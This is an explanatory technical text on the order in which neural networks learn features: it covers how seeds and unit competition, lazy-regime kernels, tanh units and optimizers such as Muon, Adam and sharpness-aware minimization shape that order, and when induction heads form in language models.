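If two networks differ only in how their units are numbered, which unit carries which feature can't affect the order in which they learn the features. Networks trained from independent seeds can have a more important difference, since two features may depend on the same unit in one network and on different units in the other.

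Suppose unit 5 starts out best placed to learn both feature 1 and feature 2. It learns feature 1 at step 1,000. Without feature 1, it would have learned feature 2 at step 1,200. Instead, the next-best unit learns feature 2 at step 4,000, after another unit has learned feature 3 at step 2,000. This seed gives the order 1, 3, 2, while a seed in which features 1 and 2 have different best-placed units could give 1, 2, 3. Ren and colleagues' greedy selection includes this kind of competition because each neuron can take only one feature.

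Sharing a unit can instead make a feature appear sooner than it would in a unit of its own. If one unit begins to learn two features that need the same output weight, learning the first enlarges that weight, which increases the gradient for the second. Sharing doesn't require a shortage of units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initial weights led several features to share one neuron even though the layer had room for all of them separately.

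Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, showed how easily the initial weights can change which neuron learns which function. Doubling a ReLU unit's output weight and halving its input weights leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged, but makes the unit turn faster towards a useful direction. The opposite rescaling makes it turn more slowly.

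Wang gave eight units the same direction and the same contribution to the output. When their scales were also the same, all eight learned the feature and shared it equally. When one unit had the fast scaling and seven had the slow scaling, the fast unit learned the whole feature and the others' contributions vanished. Both networks ended with the same function. As the fast unit fits the target, it removes the error that would otherwise have changed the slow units' directions. Wang proved this for Gaussian inputs, a single feature and a sufficiently large imbalance. In experiments with two competing features, changing only the scales also changed which units learned which feature, but Wang doesn't report whether the order of learning changed.

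To test whether competition for units delays a feature, an experimenter could train a small network on three known, independent features and record the order in which they appear in its outputs. The experimenter would then retrain the network for each seed with the same initial weights and inputs, but with feature 1 subtracted from the target. In some seeds, the unit that originally learned feature 1 will now learn feature 2. If competition had delayed feature 2, it should now appear earlier, and might overtake feature 3. In seeds where features 1 and 2 used different units, subtracting feature 1 should have little effect on the order of the other two. If a later feature instead depended on feature 1 as a prerequisite, removing feature 1 would delay that feature in every seed.

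An experimenter could use Wang's rescaling to create the competition deliberately, by giving the fast scaling either to one unit that is well placed for both features or to two units that are each well placed for one. This wouldn't change the network's initial function, but it would change the speed of learning, so each version would need its own run with feature 1 subtracted. Renumbering the units before training would check the procedure, because it should not change the order except through rounding errors. Repeating the experiment with wider layers would show how much the competition matters in larger networks, where two features are less likely to depend on the same unit because more units are available.

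## Whether the predictions hold for networks trained in practice

Most of the proofs assume very small initial weights, few layers, simple activation functions and plain gradient descent. A large language model has many layers, starts from larger weights, and usually trains with an optimizer such as Adam or Muon, which rescales the gradient before each step. When these assumptions don't hold, some plateaus in the loss disappear, and in a few cases the order of learning reverses.

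### Large initial weights

In the lazy regime, where a wide network starts from large weights, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, write the equation for the network's outputs as

dF/dt = K(Y − F).

F lists the outputs on all the training examples, and Y lists the correct outputs. K, the tangent kernel, is a matrix whose entry for two examples measures how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. K depends on the weights, but the weights barely move in the lazy regime, so K stays almost constant.

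Each eigenvector of K is then a pattern across the training examples that the network learns independently of the others. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ shrinks like e^(−κt), so the network has learned half of that pattern at time ln 2/κ. With eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 1, the half-learning times are 0.17, 0.35 and 0.69. The network still learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, but there is no plateau, because each error falls fastest at the beginning. The stages also overlap. By the time the network has learned half of the first pattern, it has learned 29 percent of the second and 16 percent of the third.

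A wide network's kernel is nearly the same for every seed because it is an average over the hidden units. Take a two-layer network with H hidden units, input weights u_i, output weights v_i and activation function σ, and divide its output by √H. The output weights then contribute

(1/H) · Σ σ(u_i·x) · σ(u_i·x′)

to the kernel's entry for the examples x and x′, and the input weights contribute a similar average. Every seed draws the u_i from the same distribution, so the average varies by only about 1/√H between seeds, or roughly 1 percent with 10,000 units.

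Training doesn't amplify a head start in the lazy regime either. If the random initial output already covers 10 percent of a pattern, the network reaches the halfway mark about 15 percent sooner, so the order can change only among patterns with similar eigenvalues. A lazy network learns patterns with equal eigenvalues at the same rate. This would happen in modular addition with one-hot inputs, for example, where the symmetry between the frequencies gives them all the same eigenvalue in a very wide network. A network with small initial weights, by contrast, can learn the frequencies in an order that depends on the seed.

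Very wide networks can also agree across seeds when their training is not lazy. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) studies μP, a way of scaling the weights and learning rate that keeps the hidden features changing during training at any width. If the batch size and number of steps stay fixed as the width grows, the predictions and loss approach a limit that is the same for every seed.

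In experiments on CIFAR-10, training pulled a few singular values of a weight matrix away from the rest, and these followed similar paths at network widths from 256 to 2,048. This fits the idea that a network adds a few directions at a time. But on ImageNet, which has many more classes, and in GPT-style language modelling, training changed the whole range of singular values. The idea may therefore describe small image classifiers better than language models.

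### Accuracy can rise before the first stage

The kernel equation also describes the start of training from very small weights. After a short time t, the output is roughly the random initial output plus t·K·Y, where K is the kernel and Y the correct labels. In a wide network, the t·K·Y term soon outweighs the initial output and pushes the output towards the correct labels. The network can therefore classify many examples correctly while its outputs are still too small to affect the loss.

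Gusev and colleagues found that this early accuracy often collapses and returns only much later. A two-layer linear network shows why. While its weights are small, a mode with singular value s has a typical size proportional to e^(2st) − e^(−2st). For modes with singular values 2 and 1, the ratio of these sizes is 2 at the start, which matches the target, but about 400 by t = 3. The weaker mode then has almost no influence on which class gets the highest score, so the network makes mistakes it didn't make earlier. Accuracy recovers once the weaker modes have grown too.

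They saw this rise, fall and recovery in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, where it repeated across five seeds, and in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It also occurred on the digits with Adam, although the drop was smaller. They proved that accuracy on one artificial task approaches 100 percent, falls to zero and returns to 100 percent. Larger initial weights made the curve rise more steadily.

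This affects how experimenters should determine when a stage occurs. If they record the first time accuracy passes a threshold, they may detect the early rise in one run and the later recovery in another, where the early peak just missed the threshold. The two runs could then seem to learn in different orders even though their modes grew in the same sequence. Recording the last time accuracy crosses the threshold would avoid this problem.

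### Tanh units

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Training has to start near an invariant manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs, and the path out of each saddle has to follow a manifold with only a few more effective units. Tanh networks that start from small weights generally don't meet the second condition.

Suppose one hidden unit's weights are twice those of another. If the units are ReLUs, the larger one always outputs twice as much, and the pair computes what a single unit could. Tanh units behave almost the same way while their inputs are tiny, since tanh(0.02) is nearly twice tanh(0.01). But tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(2) is 0.96, so once the weights have grown, the two units compute different functions and their weights don't stay proportional. The tanh network starts out with rank-one weights, as a linear network does, but nothing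 then brings it to the saddle with one effective unit.

Tanh networks can still have plateaus and learn in a stable order. Saad and Solla's long plateau occurs in a network with S-shaped units, and Saxe and colleagues' tanh network learned its modes in roughly the predicted order. The general argument for a sequence of saddles does not apply to tanh networks, but the data can still make some directions grow faster than others.

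Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each layer of a deep network separates either directions or units, depending on how its output varies with its own weights. It should separate directions if the output is linear in those weights, and units if the output is quadratic in them. In their simulations, some deep networks separated directions and others separated units. If the conjecture is right, a transformer could do both, because it combines fully connected layers with attention heads. The seed might then have little effect on the order in one part of the model and a larger effect in another.

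### Several features in one escape

The number of outputs can determine whether the first escape has an order at all. In the single-output networks that Rawal and DeWeese studied, all the target's features grow together. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the network's early overlap with feature k is proportional to

Σ β_j · (v_k·v_j),

where the sum runs over all the features, β_j is the strength of feature j, and v_j is its direction, scaled to length 1.

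If three features are perpendicular and have strengths 3, 2 and 1, their overlaps keep the ratio 3:2:1 throughout the escape, so all three are at the same fraction of their final values. If features are not perpendicular, each one's overlap also depends on the strengths of the others. For example, if two features have strengths 3 and −1 and their directions have an inner product of ½, their overlaps are in the ratio 2.5 to 0.5. The network therefore starts with a positive overlap with a feature that contributes negatively to the target.

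When a network has several outputs, the input-output correlations form a matrix that can have many modes, which can grow at different rates. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so it is unlikely to learn all its early features in a single escape of this kind.

### Muon removes the order and noise can bring it back

The choice of optimizer can change the order more than any of these properties of the network. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to about 1. This keeps the gradient's directions but discards their relative strengths, which cause a linear network to learn strong modes first.

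Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient flow with a simplified Muon that has no momentum and uses full-dataset gradients. In a two-layer linear network, all modes grow at the same speed under this simplified Muon, and each stops when it reaches its singular value s, so weaker modes finish first. Learning a mode takes time proportional to √s, whereas escaping its saddle under gradient flow takes time proportional to 1/s.

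*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that noise from small batches can restore the usual order. Suppose a gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noisy gradient has the right sign 54 percent of the time, so its sign averages 0.08. If the gradient is 0.2, the average is 0.16. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size in any single step, but over many noisy steps the average movement is proportional to that size.

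For aligned, balanced weights, their equations for the strength w of a mode are, up to the units of time,

dw/dt = √w until w reaches s, without noise,

dw/dt = √w · (s − w), with strong noise.

The next table gives the half-learning times for the three modes used earlier, again starting from w = 10⁻⁶. Each column has its own unit of time, so times can be compared only within a column.

| Singular value s | Gradient flow | Muon without noise | Muon with strong noise |
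|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The reversal in the third column depends on measuring each mode against its own final strength. If a mode instead counts as learned when w reaches 0.5, Muon without noise learns all three modes at the same time. Liu and colleagues' comparison of language models also depended on the choice of threshold.

The starting weights also matter much less under these equations. Lowering w(0) from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ delays the weakest mode by 2.3 time units under gradient flow, but by less than 0.002 under Muon without noise. Even with strong noise, the modes have no long plateau, and the slowest takes only twice as long as the fastest. The modes separate more sharply in deeper networks. As the number of layers grows, the noisy equation approaches the one for gradient flow in a two-layer network. Plain gradient descent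 doesn't need noise to learn the strongest modes first, and Corlouer and colleagues found that random batches largely preserve this order.

In Jacobs and Burkholz's simulations of matrix reconstruction, small batches produced clearer stages than the theory predicts. They suggest that real batch noise has structure that their noise model omits. Their tests on larger models measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions the weight matrices use. In a vision transformer, the effective rank of the attention weights rose by about 42 percent from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6 percent. Both results fit the predicted direction, but they describe the finished weights, not the order in which the models learned.

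Noise from random batches did not fully restore the order in two of Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments. In the first, every image of a handwritten digit also had a bright pixel whose position identified the digit. They then tested a convolutional network on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on the digit alone for a long time, whereas with Muon it began to use the pixel earlier and eventually relied on it more than on the digit. At low pixel intensity, stochastic gradient descent reached the higher accuracy on images without the pixel, but at high intensity Muon did.

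The second experiment had seven input formats and seven output formats for the same small task, and training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared representation of rank 4 that also worked for the other combinations. Simplified Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on most of the rest. Learning everything at once can therefore change the final function as well as the order of learning.

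Dragutinović and colleagues showed that in linear attention, simplified Muon also makes all the heads grow together, whereas under gradient descent they grow one at a time. This could reduce the seed's influence, because a head that starts slightly larger no longer outgrows the others. It is unclear how much of this effect remains in a large model. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) finds that Muon's tendency to keep many directions active gave it an advantage over AdamW, a variant of Adam, in small GPT-style models, but AdamW did better in a small vision transformer.

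### Adam depends on how the data are encoded

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Theorists often simplify it to sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction depends on the gradient. In the two-weight network, sign descent with steps of 0.01 brings both weights from 0.01 to 1 in 99 steps, and from 0.001 to 1 in 100. The weights no longer have to grow exponentially from their starting values, so they don't spend a long time near the saddle. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) likewise find in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* that sign descent leaves saddles more easily than gradient descent in diagonal linear networks.

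*Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) compares idealized versions of the three optimizers on a factual recall task, using a single head of linear attention. Each fact combines a subject and a relation to give an answer, as "France" and "capital" give "Paris", and every combination is equally common. If there are more subjects than relations, each relation appears in more examples than each subject does, and gradient flow learns the relations first.

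Under gradient flow, the subjects provably take √(S/R) times as long to learn as the relations, up to logarithmic factors. With S = 64 subjects and R = 16 relations, the predicted ratio is 2, and a simulation gave about 2. Under idealized Muon, the ratio was close to 1.

Under sign descent, the order depends on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. If every word has a one-hot embedding, the network learns subjects and relations at about the same time. If the embeddings of the relations and answers instead spread each word over many coordinates, the network learns the subjects first, about √S times faster than the relations. Other embeddings make the network learn the relations first, as under gradient flow.

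All these embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, so they differ only by a rotation. Rotating them does not affect gradient flow or idealized Muon, but it does affect sign descent, because it changes how the gradient divides among individual weights. The singular values of the data may therefore not be enough to predict the learning order under Adam. If the seed also chose the embeddings, it might influence the order through them, although the study does not test this.

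### Sharpness-aware minimization can favour weak features

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for solutions where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to update them. Moon, Si and Yun (2026) found in *Minor First, Major Last* that this method can amplify weak features before strong ones.

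They studied two-layer diagonal linear networks that classify a single example, whose features have strengths μ_j. Suppose both layers start with the same positive weights w_j. Apart from a common factor, each weight then grows at the relative rate

μ_j − ρ·μ_j²/n, where n = √(2·Σ μ_k²·w_k²).

The first term favours strong features, as in gradient descent. The second comes from the trial move and penalizes strong features more heavily, especially when the weights are small.

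Suppose two features have strengths 1 and 2, and ρ = 1. If all the weights are 0.5, the weaker feature grows at a rate of 0.37 while the stronger one shrinks at a rate of 0.53. If all the weights are 1, both grow, the weaker at a rate of 0.68 and the stronger at 0.74. The order reverses only when the weights are small compared with ρ. Moon and colleagues proved that if the loss goes to zero, the network eventually favours the same features as under gradient descent, so the early reversal would not be visible in the final solution.

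In another version of the method, the trial move changes every weight by exactly ρ. The seed can then determine which features the network learns at all. In a two-layer network, a feature whose weights start below ρ shrinks to zero, and one whose weights start above ρ grows. For example, if ρ = 1 and the weaker feature's weights start at 1.2 and the stronger feature's at 0.8, the network learns only the weaker feature.

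### When induction heads form

Stepwise learning also appears in networks that none of the proofs cover. Rawal and DeWeese cite a 2023 study by Simon and colleagues of residual networks trained by self-supervised learning, which uses no human labels. The loss fell in steps, as it does in small linear networks. A stepped loss curve shows that learning happens in stages, but a network trained from another seed could produce a similar curve while learning different features at each step.

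A more quantitative test concerns induction heads, which raise the probability of token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained GPT-2-style models with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. At each checkpoint, they gave the model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. They defined the emergence point as the point in training where the best head's score began to rise sharply.

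The number of training steps before this point fitted the formula

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the batch size and C is the context length in tokens. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. For B = 512 with the same context, it gives about 780 steps, or 410 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the heads forward in steps but delay them in tokens.

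Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Part of this agreement is automatic, because larger batches and contexts put more tokens into every step, which raises both counts. The formula was also fitted to the observed emergence points, so the correlation doesn't test a prediction made in advance. When six of the configurations were repeated with three seeds each, the emergence points varied little between seeds, and the formula fitted each seed's results well. These repeats are better evidence that the timing is stable.

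Model size had no significant effect on the emergence point. This resembles what happens with a separation between directions, where extra hidden units barely change the timing. It differs from linear attention, where extra heads shorten the plateaus. But model size is only a rough stand-in for the number of heads, and these models used full softmax attention.

Other results fit the theories less well. In gradient flow, batch size has no effect on the number of steps, because every step uses the exact gradient. The exponent of 0.37 must therefore come from something the theory leaves out, such as noise. In theory, a stronger signal should also make the heads emerge earlier. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of training passages that contained repeated pairs of tokens, the heads tended to emerge earlier, but this effect was not statistically significant. The heads' scores did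 rise more steeply after the heads emerged.

A further experiment trained 60 models on artificial text to test which repetitions matter. The text varied in how often the first token of a pair reappeared, and in how often the same second token followed when it did. Induction heads formed when the first token reappeared 10 percent of the time and the same second token followed in 90 percent of those cases, but not when the percentages were swapped. Both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs, so that number alone can't be the signal strength. The data affect whether the heads form, but a theory of their timing would need a better measure of the signal.

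### Telling a mechanism from a resemblance

These results may mean that practical networks learn in a similar order for the reasons the theories give. Rawal and DeWeese's predictions of escape times on real images support this explanation because they used a signal strength computed from the data. The differences between optimizers also support it. In theory, removing the gradient's size should eliminate the strong features' lead, and in the digit experiment the network began to rely on the pixel earlier with Muon than with stochastic gradient descent.

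The other reading is that the resemblance is only superficial. Networks also learn features with strong signals first in the lazy regime, where there are no saddles, and the same order can arise without any difference in signal strength if one feature is a prerequisite for another. Jumps in the learning coefficient don't distinguish these cases, because several of the theories predict them. The induction-head results concern a single ability, so they show that its timing is repeatable but don't show whether networks learn several abilities in a consistent order.

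To test whether frequency sets the order, an experimenter could add two sets of invented facts to the training text of a small language model. The sets would match in form and number of facts, but one would appear, say, 1.5 times as often. The experimenter would train the model from 20 seeds, then swap the frequencies and retrain from the same initial weights. If the models learned the more frequent set first both times, that would show that frequency sets the order. It wouldn't identify the mechanism, because a lazy network would also learn the more frequent set first.

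Varying the initialization scale and the optimizer can further distinguish the explanations. If the order comes from growth out of small weights, starting from smaller weights should lengthen the time between learning the two sets of facts. Training with Muon should shrink or reverse this gap when the batches are very large, and small batches should bring it back. Every run would need to use the same fixed accuracy threshold for counting a set as learned, since a relative threshold can reverse the order by itself. If none of these changes affects the gap, frequency may still set the order, but not through the saddle-to-saddle mechanism.
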